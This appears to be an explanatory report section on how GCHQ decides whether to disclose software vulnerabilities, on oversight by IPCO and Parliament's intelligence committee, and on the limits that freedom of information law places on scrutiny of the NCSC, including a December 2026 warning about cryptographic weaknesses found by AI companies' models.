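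GCHQ decides through the Equities Process, in which an "equity" is a vulnerability it knows about. GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) first published the process on 29 November 2018. They said they had a proud history of finding and reporting weaknesses, but "we do not disclose every vulnerability we find". The NCSC's own researchers look for flaws in everything from software with millions of users to niche equipment, according to Punchline Gloucester's *GCHQ doesn’t always tell companies about vulnerable software*.

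The danger of keeping a flaw secret had become obvious the year before. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a tool, EternalBlue, that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained a copy. Nicholas Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ’s Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, recounts that the NSA then told Microsoft, which issued a patch before the group released the tool. Two months after the patch, the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to spread around the world, locking people's files and demanding payment. The attack cost the National Health Service an estimated £92 million, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

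Microsoft had already called for an international agreement requiring governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling them. Rob Joyce, the US cybersecurity coordinator, argued against full disclosure in a White House blog post because governments can't see which flaws their adversaries have found, so the ones they disclose are unlikely to be the ones their adversaries are using. If he is right, disclosure gives up intelligence and protects few people. But EternalBlue shows that adversaries may be able to steal a flaw they would never have found themselves.

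### The rules GCHQ published

GCHQ's default is to tell the vendor about a flaw. Ian Levy wrote that there had to be "a very good reason not to". He said the reason could be an overriding intelligence case or a risk that disclosure would make the product's users less safe. Disclosure can put users at risk because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixed. If many customers are slow to install the patch, as they were before WannaCry, they may be in more danger than when nobody outside GCHQ knew about the flaw.

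Robert Hannigan had described the same default a year earlier, after the American government published its own rules. He told Levi Maxey of The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that the default in both countries had always been public safety and cyber security. Under this default, whoever wants to keep a flaw secret has to make the case for it. The test is whether secrecy has a "clear and overriding" benefit for national security, according to *The Equities Process*, a page by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which independently oversees the use of surveillance powers.

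Officials consider three criteria, according to ITPro. The first is whether the danger from the flaw can be reduced and whether disclosing it would harm national security. The second is how useful the flaw would be for intelligence. The third is the risk to Britain and its allies if the flaw isn't disclosed. To judge that risk, officials ask how likely someone else is to find and exploit the flaw, which sectors would be exposed and how much damage an attack could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*.

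IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* overstates the case when it calls these criteria objective, because there is no common unit for comparing the value of reading a smuggler's messages with the safety of a hospital. Levy was more candid when he said that the process relied on "expert judgement around very detailed technical issues".

Several groups of officials can make the decision. IPCO describes who belongs to them, and the news site Bailiwick Express explains how a case moves up when officials can't agree:

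| Who considers the flaw | Membership | When |
|---|---|---|
| Equities Technical Panel | Specialists from across the intelligence agencies | First |
| GCHQ Equity Board | A senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, as chair; other agencies and departments "as required" | If the panel can't agree |
| NCSC chief executive | Advised by the Equities Oversight Committee, which the chief executive chairs | If the board can't agree |
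| Director of GCHQ, then the foreign secretary if needed | – | In exceptional cases |

The oversight committee also checks that the process is working properly. IPCO's account doesn't support ITPro's claim that all three bodies consist of industry experts. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed the publication of the process but complained that nearly all the decision-makers came from the intelligence community. It also pointed out, in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, that GCHQ had not named the other departments on the board. The vendor can't have a seat, because inviting it would disclose the flaw. But the health department could represent hospitals without revealing the flaw to the public, and outsiders can't tell whether it ever does.

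GCHQ's disclosure process excludes flaws shared by allies such as the NSA, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. Allies would presumably stop sharing flaws if GCHQ could disclose them. Still, the exclusion leaves a large gap. If the NSA shared a flaw as dangerous as the one behind EternalBlue, no British board would weigh the risk to British hospitals, even if many more British hospitals than American ones used the affected software.

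GCHQ's officials review every decision within 12 months, or sooner if they get new evidence.

### A made-up flaw

Suppose a GCHQ analyst trying to get into an arms smuggler's network finds a flaw in the smuggler's office router. The flaw lets anyone take control of the router by sending it a certain message over the internet. Thousands of British businesses and doctors' surgeries use the same model.

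The technical panel would ask whether an attacker could write a program that uses the flaw to spread from router to router by itself. An official explaining the process told Bailiwick Express that they would have pushed for disclosure of the flaw behind WannaCry because it allowed this kind of spread, and that a similar one "would almost certainly have been disclosed". If the router flaw also allows it, the panel would probably agree to tell the manufacturer, and the case would end there.

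But suppose the attack works only when the owner has turned on an unusual setting. The smuggler has done so, and few other people have any reason to. Some of the panel argue that nobody else is likely to find the flaw and that the smuggler's messages could save lives. Others reply that they can't be sure how surgeries have set up their routers. The panel can't agree, so the case goes to the Equity Board, which might bring in the health department. If the board is split too, the decision goes to the NCSC's chief executive, who takes advice from the oversight committee and, in this example, decides to keep the flaw secret.

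Five months later, the NCSC's incident team finds that criminals have used the flaw to break into a surgery. This is new evidence, so officials reconsider the case early and report the flaw. The manufacturer has to write a patch and the surgeries have to install it, while the criminals already have a working attack. The early review limits the damage, but it depends on someone noticing the first break-in. If the criminals avoid detection, officials may not reconsider the flaw until the 12 months are up.

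### BlueKeep

In 2019 the NCSC reported BlueKeep, a flaw in older versions of Windows that let an attacker take complete control of a computer remotely without logging in. Intelligence agencies prize flaws of this kind. Microsoft considered BlueKeep serious enough to issue patches even for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which it no longer supported.

Weaver offered three possible explanations for the NCSC's report:

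- GCHQ found the flaw and reported it without ever using it. This would mean that the Equities Process strongly favours defence.
- GCHQ found the flaw and used it for spying, then reported it after learning that an adversary had discovered it too, probably by studying one of GCHQ's attacks. The process would then favour spying, but officials would be watching for changes in the risk. Weaver thought he would probably adopt this policy himself if he ran the agency.
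- GCHQ caught an adversary using the flaw. This would be a big success for its defensive work.

He thought each of these reflected well on GCHQ and asked it to say which was true. He argued that answering would reveal nothing, because there was no adversary in the first case and the adversary in the other two already knew what had happened. It is unclear whether GCHQ ever answered.

Weaver underestimated the harm that answering could do. If GCHQ had used BlueKeep for spying, the adversary who discovered this would already know, but an admission would prompt other targets, who might not know, to search their old records. If GCHQ had caught an adversary using the flaw, the adversary could see that Microsoft had issued a patch, but might not know whether GCHQ had detected the attack or found the flaw independently. GCHQ also couldn't answer only when the truth was harmless, because its silence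 the next time would be revealing.

To judge how GCHQ applies its default, the public needs to know which explanation is right. BlueKeep shows that GCHQ will disclose a very powerful flaw in some circumstances. But people heard about BlueKeep because the NCSC reported it, and they don't hear about the flaws that GCHQ keeps. One disclosure is therefore poor evidence of how often GCHQ discloses flaws.

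### Would a separate NCSC have less say?

Some critics blame the NCSC's place inside GCHQ for the conflict of interest. Levy disagreed, arguing in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine that the rest of the intelligence community would still look for flaws if the NCSC were separate. He argued that the NCSC would then be much less likely to see those flaws or "have a voice in how they're handled", and that Britain would probably be less safe.

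He was right that moving the NCSC would not stop GCHQ from spying. The board's chair now usually comes from the NCSC, and the NCSC's chief executive has the final say in most disputed cases. The head of an outside agency might struggle to get that much power over GCHQ's secrets.

But Levy assumed that the government would move the NCSC out of GCHQ and change nothing else. Parliament could also require GCHQ to bring every flaw to a board chaired by the separate NCSC, whose officials could keep their security clearances. This would give the NCSC a formal say, but the informal contact between colleagues would be harder to replace. An NCSC engineer who works with GCHQ's analysts may hear about a flaw early, or notice that nobody has brought it to the panel.

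The strongest reason for separation is that the NCSC's chief executive reports to GCHQ's director. A chief executive who orders the disclosure of a valuable flaw takes a tool away from their own boss's intelligence staff. If the chief executive refers a hard case upwards, it goes first to the same director. SecurityWeek noted that a parliamentary committee had recently heard of "unresolved tensions" arising from the NCSC's status as part of GCHQ.

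A separate NCSC could also report every flaw its own researchers found, without asking whether GCHQ wanted to use it. But it might no longer learn about the flaws GCHQ's intelligence analysts found. Whether this trade-off would be worthwhile depends largely on how many serious flaws each group finds, and GCHQ does not appear to have published those numbers.

### What IPCO found

GCHQ's director asked the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), one of several bodies that oversee the intelligence agencies, to check how the process worked. Levy said this provided "world class assurance". SecurityWeek was sceptical because the law forbids the Commissioner to jeopardise intelligence operations, which it thought effectively ruled out any active involvement in the process.

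In 2019 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) visited GCHQ twice for detailed briefings and observed a meeting of the Equity Board. IPCO reported that GCHQ was making careful, evidence-based decisions about individual vulnerabilities, but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the "aggregate risk" of these decisions over time.

This is a serious criticism. Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance each year of finding each flaw that GCHQ keeps secret. That risk may be acceptable for one flaw. But if GCHQ keeps 10 such flaws, and the chances are independent, outsiders have a 40% chance of finding at least one within a year. With 50 flaws, the chance is 92%. Officials could therefore make a reasonable decision about each flaw and still expose the country to a total risk that none of them would have accepted.

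Theft adds to this risk, and one thief could take many flaws at once. In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their removable media, such as USB sticks and laptops. Both agencies could not find a considerable number of devices. Some of these might have held top-secret material, though most were encrypted or needed a PIN. IPCO did not suggest that any held details of flaws, but the losses are a reason to doubt that GCHQ can keep every secret safe.

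IPCO also recommended that decisions refer explicitly to the NCSC's assessments of cyber risk where relevant. This suggests that some had not, which is surprising because the NCSC's chief executive oversees the process. IPCO wanted better ministerial oversight too. The foreign secretary has a legal duty to consider the public interest in secure telecommunications, and IPCO asked GCHQ to think about how much of its judgements he needed to see to fulfil that duty. IPCO expected GCHQ to send him a first annual report on the process in due course.

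This oversight was voluntary until 8 December 2022, when regulations gave it a legal basis. Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, welcomed the change in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2022* (2024), having argued in earlier reports that the law should set out all his functions. A dispute over other intelligence records shows why a legal basis matters. After an inspection in 2023, the Foreign Office refused to show IPCO some documents. It handed them over the following year, after a change of foreign secretary and a formal request under Leveson's legal powers.

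IPCO still can't veto a decision to keep a flaw secret. Its judicial commissioners have to approve most warrants for breaking into computers and phones, so they have some control over how the agencies use flaws. But a warrant concerns the target's privacy, and keeping a flaw secret also affects everyone else who uses the same product.

### How many flaws does GCHQ keep?

IPCO's latest report, the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), contains much less about the process. It lists the process among the duties that Leveson has taken on since 2017 without extra funding, but its chapter on inspection findings does not cover it.

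A change of format may be part of the explanation. IPCO no longer gives each agency its own chapter and reports only the compliance problems it considers most significant, so its inspectors may have found nothing serious. Leveson also told the prime minister that the report covered everything and that he did not need to send a separate letter about sensitive details, although he had sent one in previous years. He is therefore less likely to have held back serious criticism. But readers can't tell whether inspectors looked at the process that year, or whether GCHQ ever dealt with the concern about aggregate risk.

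GCHQ does not appear to have published how many flaws it keeps secret, for how long, or how many it discloses. A freedom of information request would not help, because section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that comes from GCHQ or relates to it. The exemption now also covers the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO).

The American government has published a little more than GCHQ. Its charter for the equivalent process names the agencies that take part, while GCHQ refers only to other departments "as required". The charter also explains why the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, coordinate the process instead of a single agency. American officials write an annual report that they may give to Congress. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), Joyce said the NSA had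 historically told vendors about more than 90% of the flaws it discovered.

That percentage is of limited use without a total, because the withheld flaws could number ten or several hundred. An agency can also raise the percentage by reporting many minor flaws and withholding the few that could disable a hospital network. A breakdown of the flaws by severity, showing how long the agency had withheld each group, would be more useful.

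Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure told SecurityWeek that governments should publish the number of flaws they disclose and the number they keep. He thought this would help hold them to the default without revealing any details. An adversary might learn something about GCHQ's work from a sudden rise in the number kept, but rounded totals published a year or two late would reveal very little. IPCO already publishes the number of warrants for hacking into specific targets' equipment (3,028 in 2024, across intelligence agencies and law enforcement bodies), so the government evidently accepts that this total can be public.

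## What stays secret, and who can check it?

Nobody outside government can make GCHQ publish how many flaws it keeps secret. Classification protects sources, methods and the evidence behind some warnings, but it explains only part of what the public can't find out about the NCSC. Much of the other information is harmless, yet the public has no right to it under freedom of information law. The government also keeps secret GCHQ's budget and the share of its effort that goes on cyber security.

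### A warning without its evidence

In December 2026 the NCSC had to warn the public about a danger it could not describe. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that an ordinary computer can't solve in a reasonable time. A powerful enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could solve them. The NCSC had already been asking organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a set of replacement methods that run on ordinary computers and should resist attacks by quantum ones as well.

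On 2 December the NSA and two other American bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Yet the NSA urged the operators of America's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch.

Ollie Whitehouse, speaking for the NCSC, told journalists the next day, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he said questions about who made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

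Intelligence agencies generally let whoever supplied a secret decide when to release it, so the NCSC may have had little choice. The allies' trust, which Hannigan valued, probably got the NCSC the news early, but it also limited what Whitehouse could say.

Two days before the American warning, the AI company Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical quantum attack on the new post-quantum standards. The NCSC judged that the research did not threaten the standards and told organisations to keep to the existing timetable (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Cryptographers could check that judgement against the published research, but they had no research to check when Whitehouse said that the other discovery posed "no immediate threat".

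They could only guess. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, offered three possible explanations:

- Someone has found a faster way to solve one of the underlying mathematical problems. If it worked efficiently on an ordinary computer, he thought, this would be "fairly serious".
- Someone has found a better method for quantum computers, so that a smaller or less reliable machine could break the encryption.
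- Someone has found a better way to correct the errors that quantum computers make, which could also reduce the size of machine an attacker needs.

He said that nothing public made any of these more or less likely. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a few days later the two companies confirmed that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses. If the flaws have always existed, they presumably lie in the cryptography itself, which counts against the explanation about error correction. The companies are keeping their methods secret too.

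### What could readers do about it?

The NCSC statement *NCSC advises urgent action on migration to post-quantum cryptography* asked organisations to follow the agency's existing timetable. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) adds that the statement was for organisations with high-value data and critical systems, and that they should aim to finish the most important work by 1 January 2031. Under the timetable in the NCSC's *pqc migration roadmap unveiled*, organisations should know which of their systems need new encryption and have a plan by 2028, make the most important changes by 2031, and finish everything by 2035.

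Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and that anyone using reputable services and devices with automatic updates would get it without doing anything. He told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

An IT manager could start on the list of systems, but couldn't tell which to fix first. Suppose a hospital has two systems that use different encryption algorithms, and can afford to upgrade only one this year. If its managers knew which algorithm had the flaw, the choice might be easy. Without knowing, they can only start with the system that holds the more sensitive data. They also can't judge whether a spy who copied their encrypted files years ago can now read them.

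Naming the algorithm would help the hospital, but it would also let every hostile state direct its own mathematicians and AI models at that algorithm, so withholding the name was reasonable. The NCSC could still give some advice that holds whichever algorithm is weak. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), an NCSC blog post by "Flo D" from the same week, is about building systems whose owners can replace one encryption method with another as cryptography changes.

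The advice on timing was harder to interpret. The NCSC called for urgent action but did not change its deadlines. Whitehouse's main point was that some organisations had treated the deadlines as optional and should stop. OpenAI and Anthropic, which know what the flaws are, plan to switch their systems by mid-2027, three and a half years before the NCSC's deadline for the most important work. An AI company can replace its software faster than a hospital can and has more to fear from foreign spies, so the companies' earlier date doesn't prove that the NCSC's deadline is too late. But a reader who can't see the evidence may reasonably give more weight to the companies' plans than to the official reassurance.

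### Why information requests fail

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public authority for information it holds. The authority normally has 20 working days to reply. Someone who disagrees with a refusal can complain to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and then appeal to a tribunal. GCHQ, including the NCSC, is outside the Act because the Act's definition of a government department leaves out the intelligence agencies. The NCSC can therefore refuse to say, for example, how many harmless websites its filter has blocked by mistake, without giving a reason.

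Under section 23 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, other public authorities, such as ministries, councils and state schools, can withhold anything that GCHQ supplied to them, "directly or indirectly", and anything that "relates to" GCHQ. The exemption is absolute. The authority doesn't have to show that releasing the information would do harm, and in most cases nobody weighs the public interest in releasing it. According to the ICO's *Section 23*, guidance for public authorities, "relates to" covers anything concerning or linked to a security body's activities. The exemption even covers GCHQ's public statements, such as its Twitter posts.

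The Act has a separate national security exemption for information that falls outside Section 23. The ICO's *Section 24* explains that an authority using this exemption has to consider the public interest. A request about GCHQ usually fails before anyone considers the public interest.

An authority can also refuse to say whether it has the information. The ICO's example is a request to the Home Office about a security agency's investigation of a Mr X. Either a yes or a no would reveal whether the agency was investigating him, so the Home Office may "neither confirm nor deny" that it has the information. It may also have to give this answer when it holds nothing. If it said "we have nothing" every year and then refused to comment, Mr X would know that something had changed. The right to neither confirm nor deny is absolute too, according to the ICO's *how sections 23 and 24 interact*.

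There are some limits. A parish council could not refuse to say whether it had information about a plot to assassinate a politician, because it would have no reason to have any. The ICO also expects authorities to separate out material whose link to a security body is too remote. People once asked for the government's legal advice on a drone strike in Syria that killed two British citizens. A tribunal ruled that some of the legal analysis fell outside Section 23, but other exemptions still kept it from the requesters.

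Officials have to weigh the public interest before withholding records that are more than 20 years old and held by the National Archives. The NCSC's first records could qualify for this test from 2037, if GCHQ has handed them over by then.

When someone complains about a refusal, the ICO may accept a written explanation from a senior official who has seen the material, instead of examining it itself. It can demand to see the material if the explanation isn't enough. A minister can also sign a certificate stating that the information comes from or relates to a security body, which settles the matter unless a tribunal overturns it. The protected bodies include the ISC, Parliament's intelligence committee, which oversees GCHQ, so requesters can't obtain what the committee has told a department either.

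### What changed when CERT-UK joined GCHQ

The Act used to cover one part of what is now the NCSC. The Open Rights Group's *CERT-UK* says that the computer emergency response team CERT-UK belonged to the Cabinet Office from its launch in March 2014 until the NCSC took over its work in October 2016. The catalogue entry for The National Archives' *CERT-UK Website* also lists the Cabinet Office as the creator of the team's website. The Cabinet Office is an ordinary government department under the Act, so anyone could send it a request about CERT-UK.

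A requester might not have got much, because the Cabinet Office could use Section 23 to withhold anything CERT-UK had received from GCHQ. It was willing to use the exemption. In *Cabinet Office* (2015), the ICO agreed that the department could refuse to confirm or deny holding information about newspaper reports that FBI agents would guard British airports. But to withhold facts about CERT-UK itself, such as its rent or staff turnover, officials would have needed a specific exemption, and the requester could have challenged its use. It is unclear how many people tried to get such information.

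Members of Parliament could ask about CERT-UK too, but they did not always get the figures they asked for. One MP asked how many organisations the government's response team had helped each year. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister replied that CERT-UK had dealt with 1,170 incidents since its launch, but did not give the number of organisations or any yearly figures.

The public lost its right to request information about CERT-UK's work under the Freedom of Information Act when that work moved to GCHQ. None of the founders' reasons for choosing GCHQ, such as its skills, data and allies, required this. Parliament could have kept the NCSC's unclassified work under the Act. The Act's existing exemption for information supplied in confidence could have addressed any worry companies had about their incident reports becoming public.

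The Cabinet Office has also withheld its guidelines on answering information requests about cyber attacks. In *Cabinet Office* (2018), the ICO ruled that Section 23 allowed this, but found that the Cabinet Office had missed the 20-day deadline.

The exemption also explains why the published 2019 Huawei report carried a notice saying it was exempt from the Act. The NCSC's (2024) slides on post-quantum cryptography, which are on the website of Oxford's mathematics department, carry a similar notice. The exemption depends on who supplied the information, not on whether it is secret. Anyone can read the slides because the NCSC chose to release them. When it publishes less, as with the detailed reports on Active Cyber Defence, nobody can use the Act to make it continue publishing them.

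### The schools programme

Matt Kennard of Declassified UK, an investigative news site, first approached GCHQ in September 2019 about the Cyber Schools Hub, an NCSC programme that operated mainly in Gloucestershire schools. Over the next few months the NCSC gave him some basic information but refused him an interview with an administrator and a visit to a school.

Kennard then sent an information request to Cleeve School, the leading school in the programme. The teacher in charge refused it under Section 23 and pointed out that he did not have to consider the public interest. His reading of the law was probably sound for most of the information, since the NCSC ran the programme. The ICO's guidance suggests that the school should still have looked for anything only remotely connected to GCHQ. It is unclear whether the school did so, or whether Kennard complained to the ICO.

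In February 2020 he went to the school in person. The receptionist promised to arrange an interview, made a phone call and then said that everyone was busy. A GCHQ employee sent an email about him 37 minutes after he asked for the interview, with the subject line "Watch out watch out there's a journo about". Declassified UK concluded that the school had probably tipped off GCHQ and that GCHQ had told it not to help. The timing supports the claim that the school tipped off GCHQ, but none of the emails Declassified UK quotes shows GCHQ instructing the school.

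Declassified UK published its first article on 2 June. It reported that the programme was in twice as many schools as officials had claimed and had reached at least 22,000 children. An internal email that day called the article "a negative long-read", listed six new questions from Kennard and said "we will not be engaging further". The NCSC did not reply to his last three emails about the programme.

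He obtained these messages with a subject access request, which lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds on them. This right under data protection law applies to GCHQ, although the Freedom of Information Act does not. GCHQ sent him six internal emails, some of which were replies to messages it had not released. He had a legal right to some of what GCHQ's staff had written about him, but not to the number of schools in the programme.

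The NCSC told Declassified UK that "public engagement is at the heart of everything" it does. It said it had considered the requests carefully, as it would for any other publication, and had provided background information and an on-the-record comment. That is a reasonably fair description of the months before June, but it doesn't explain why the NCSC stopped answering.

Declassified UK calls this blacklisting and argues that it appears to breach the Civil Service Code, which forbids officials to discriminate unjustifiably against particular people. The site was a party to the dispute, and no press office has to answer every question from every reporter. GCHQ's staff also believed they had already rebutted Kennard's claims. But when an ordinary department ignores a reporter, the reporter can put the same questions in an information request and appeal if officials refuse, which Kennard could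 not do with the NCSC.

### How much money, and how many people?

The £1.9 billion that George Osborne announced in 2015 funded a national programme that involved many departments as well as the NCSC. In 2018 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy complained that the government would publish nothing about the programme except this total. Tech Monitor reported that the committee accepted the need to keep some parts secret, but found the lack of transparency about so much public money "of serious concern". The committee's strongest argument was that the government had published annual reports and a broad breakdown of spending for the previous programme, which ran from 2011 to 2016. The government evidently thought this was safe at the time.

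The committee asked ministers to resume the annual reports, with spending broken down by activity and department, and to support an audit of the whole programme by the National Audit Office. The audit office published a review of the programme in March 2019.

Figures for GCHQ itself come mainly from the ISC. Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) puts the combined budget of the intelligence agencies at about £4.5 billion for 2022/23. For GCHQ it gives the following:

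| GCHQ in 2022/23 | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Spending | Withheld |
| Staff in March 2023 | 7,162 |
| New recruits | 586, against a first target of 820 |
| Effort on engineering | 18% |
| Effort on "capability exploitation" | 18% |
| Effort on corporate services | 12% |
| Effort on IT services | 11% |
| Effort on cyber security | Withheld |
| Effort on missions such as counter-terrorism and offensive cyber | Withheld |

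The four published shares add up to 59%. If the list is complete, cyber security and the intelligence missions together make up the remaining 41%, so cyber security's share is less than that. The NCSC's share of GCHQ could be higher or lower than the cyber security figure, because some of the engineers and IT staff presumably work for the NCSC.

The ISC says that publishing each agency's spending would help adversaries work out the scale and focus of its activities. This is a good reason to hide how much GCHQ spends on Russia, but a weaker one for hiding its total spending on cyber security, since the NCSC does most of that work in public. MI5 lets the committee publish how it divides its effort between counter-terrorism (54%), hostile states (29%) and Northern Ireland (17%), which seems at least as revealing as a total for cyber security would be.

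The report has very little else about the NCSC's work that year. None of the major GCHQ achievements it lists concerns the NCSC, which is named only because one of its staff was recognised as an influential Muslim in technology.

### Parliament's secret committee

The ISC's nine members, who come from both Houses of Parliament, can see far more than they publish. They oversee the agencies' policies, spending and administration, and routinely read highly classified material. They can also examine operations, though the law mostly confines them to past ones of significant national interest. The latest annual report lists Richard Horne and GCHQ's director among the witnesses. The members could ask Horne which algorithms the AI companies had broken and whether the NCSC's 2031 deadline was still safe.

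Before publishing a report, the committee sends it to the agencies, which can ask for cuts. If the committee refuses a cut that an agency considers essential, the head of the agency has to argue for it in person. The prime minister then reviews the text, and the committee can't publish until it has satisfied the prime minister or removed the disputed material. The committee marks each cut with asterisks so readers can see where text is missing.

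This process can take years. The committee began an inquiry into intelligence partnerships with other countries in October 2019 and published its report in December 2023. It blamed the agencies for some of the delay. If it held a similar inquiry into the December 2026 warning, its report might come out long after most organisations had replaced their encryption.

Woods, McNamara and Townend (2021), in *Executive Accountability and National Security*, describe bodies like the ISC as "trusted intermediaries" that see the secrets on Parliament's behalf and report back. This replaces general transparency with "transparency to the trusted few". The three legal scholars argue that reporting back is the weak point, because the government controls what the intermediary may report.

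Their clearest example of government control is a power in the Telecommunications Act 1984 that let a minister issue secret orders for national security. The minister had to show Parliament each order unless the minister thought disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or someone's commercial interests. No minister ever showed Parliament one. A parliamentary committee looked for information about the orders in 2012 and found none. Ministers apparently did not reveal until March 2015 that the orders had been used to collect data in bulk.

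Trusted intermediaries have done better than that in GCHQ's case. The ISC publicly criticised the Huawei laboratory, as IPCO did GCHQ's assessment of the flaws it keeps secret. Woods and her colleagues accept that such bodies can provide some accountability in particular cases, but doubt that this can make up for a general lack of openness, because faults in the system may stay hidden and the public has little reason for confidence.

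The ISC made a similar complaint about itself in December 2025, reporting that problems with its staffing, governance and remit had at times left it "unable to perform its statutory functions". The Cabinet Office employs the committee's staff, although the committee oversees parts of the Cabinet Office, and the committee accused it of continued interference. The government had agreed in 2013 that the committee should have about 15 staff and £1.84 million a year. By 2024/25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to nine staff and £1.425 million, although the bodies the committee oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. In 2022/23 the committee had about £1 for every £2,700 that the intelligence agencies spent.

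The committee had also not met a prime minister since December 2014, after 20 years of annual meetings. It has an interest in asking for more money, but the figures are stark on their own. The government has begun to respond. The prime minister offered a meeting in December 2024, and officials confirmed in May 2025 that the committee could have 15 more staff, but the committee was still waiting for its revised budget when it wrote the report.

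The remit of the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) is still a problem. The committee oversees the organisations named in a memorandum it agreed with the prime minister in 2013, but the government has since given security work to teams in other departments. The ordinary parliamentary committees that oversee those departments can't routinely handle secret material. The ISC wants its remit to cover all intelligence and security work across government. It does not currently oversee the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes the AI Security Institute.

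## Do security researchers and the public trust the NCSC?

People who can't inspect the NCSC's evidence have to decide how far to trust the agency itself. They may trust its competence (its staff understand computer security), its honesty (they say what they believe and admit what they don't know), or its motives (its advice serves the people who receive it, not GCHQ's interest in reading their messages). Someone can have one kind of trust without the others. A researcher may follow the NCSC's advice on passwords but suspect its motives because GCHQ keeps some software flaws secret. A journalist who knows that the NCSC stopped answering questions about its schools programme may doubt its candour but still think highly of its engineers.

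### What industry and a think tank told MPs

The warmest praise comes from the hearing that MPs held in July 2025. Matt Western asked two of the witnesses for their views as "external, independent observers". One of them, Katharina Sommer, replied that she was not especially independent, because her company, NCC Group, had been the NCSC's partner from the outset. According to Beyond the Vote, she said foreign delegations came to Britain to learn how the NCSC had made private companies "true partners". She also said that cyber security specialists respected the NCSC enormously, even though only 1% of businesses name it as a source of advice.

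Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the think tank RUSI, had less of a stake. He thought the NCSC was probably still the best agency of its kind in the world. It had been ahead of industry in preparing for post-quantum cryptography, and he praised its technical work on Huawei and how it explained that work to the public. But he thought its leaders seemed frustrated that so few organisations followed their guidance.

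Ciaran Martin told the MPs about a serious attack on Redcar and Cleveland council that put vulnerable children's services at risk. The NCSC sent a team who slept in the office until they had finished. According to Martin, the head of the council later told a parliamentary committee that the NCSC had been the most helpful part of government. This is good evidence of competence and effort, though it comes second-hand from the agency's former chief executive.

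Martin also said that American companies want legal guarantees before they share information with the government or each other, but British companies rarely asked for them. He told the British companies that he would have to call the whole thing off if lawyers got involved. Their willingness to share is better evidence of trust than praise, because a company that shares details of an attack without legal protection is taking a real risk and must have some faith in the NCSC's discretion. The NCSC needs that faith because, according to MacColl, much of what it knows about incidents comes from private companies, especially large American security vendors.

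Even so, three witnesses can't speak for the thousands of people who work in computer security, and one of them was defending his own record. The hearing was about economic security, so they had little reason to discuss whether GCHQ's spying affects the NCSC's advice. Their evidence is mainly about the NCSC's competence and how well it treats the companies it works with.

### What polls of the public measure

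Polls on the intelligence agencies cover a broader question, and their respondents know much less. In RUSI's *‘More Open to Stay Secret’* (2021), Dan Lomas cites a recent YouGov poll in which 58% of respondents had "a great deal" or "some" trust in Britain's agencies. Another 16% had "not much" and 7% had none, which leaves 19% who presumably didn't know. Lomas does not give the sample size, the interview dates or the full question.

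He compares these figures with 2019 research by the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament. It found that 33% of the public had confidence in the government, 62% in the judiciary and 74% in the military. The comparison is rough because the surveys were separate and may have used different wording, but the agencies clearly scored higher than the government.

None of this measures trust in the NCSC. The 58% covers all the agencies, and Lomas notes that the public knows less about GCHQ than about MI5 or MI6, so many respondents were probably thinking of the other two. A separate figure for GCHQ would not measure trust in the NCSC either, because someone may want GCHQ to spy on terrorists but feel uneasy about taking its advice on how to lock a phone, and a shopkeeper may like the NCSC's advice without knowing that it is part of GCHQ.

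By 2021 the agencies were trying to communicate more with the public. GCHQ had joined Twitter in 2016 with the message "Hello, world", and its director of strategy, Jo Cavan, had gone on a BBC radio phone-in to deny that GCHQ read everybody's emails. Lomas welcomed this, but he wrote that the public still had little understanding of the agencies' work and didn't read their websites or the reports of Parliament's intelligence committee. He wanted the agencies to be in the news more often, and not only when something had gone wrong.

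Lomas argues that greater openness supports the agencies' democratic "licence to operate", but his own evidence makes it hard to credit openness with the trust they already have. If most people trust the agencies and few know what they do, the trust must come mainly from something else, such as general respect for people who protect the country. Openness may matter more to the few people who read what GCHQ publishes, including security researchers.

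### Adding a silent participant

Researchers have the most reason to question the NCSC's motives on encryption. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices in a conversation have the keys to its messages. The company that runs the service can't read the messages, so it can't give the police readable copies even if they have a warrant. This protects people from criminals and foreign spies but makes it harder for GCHQ to collect intelligence.

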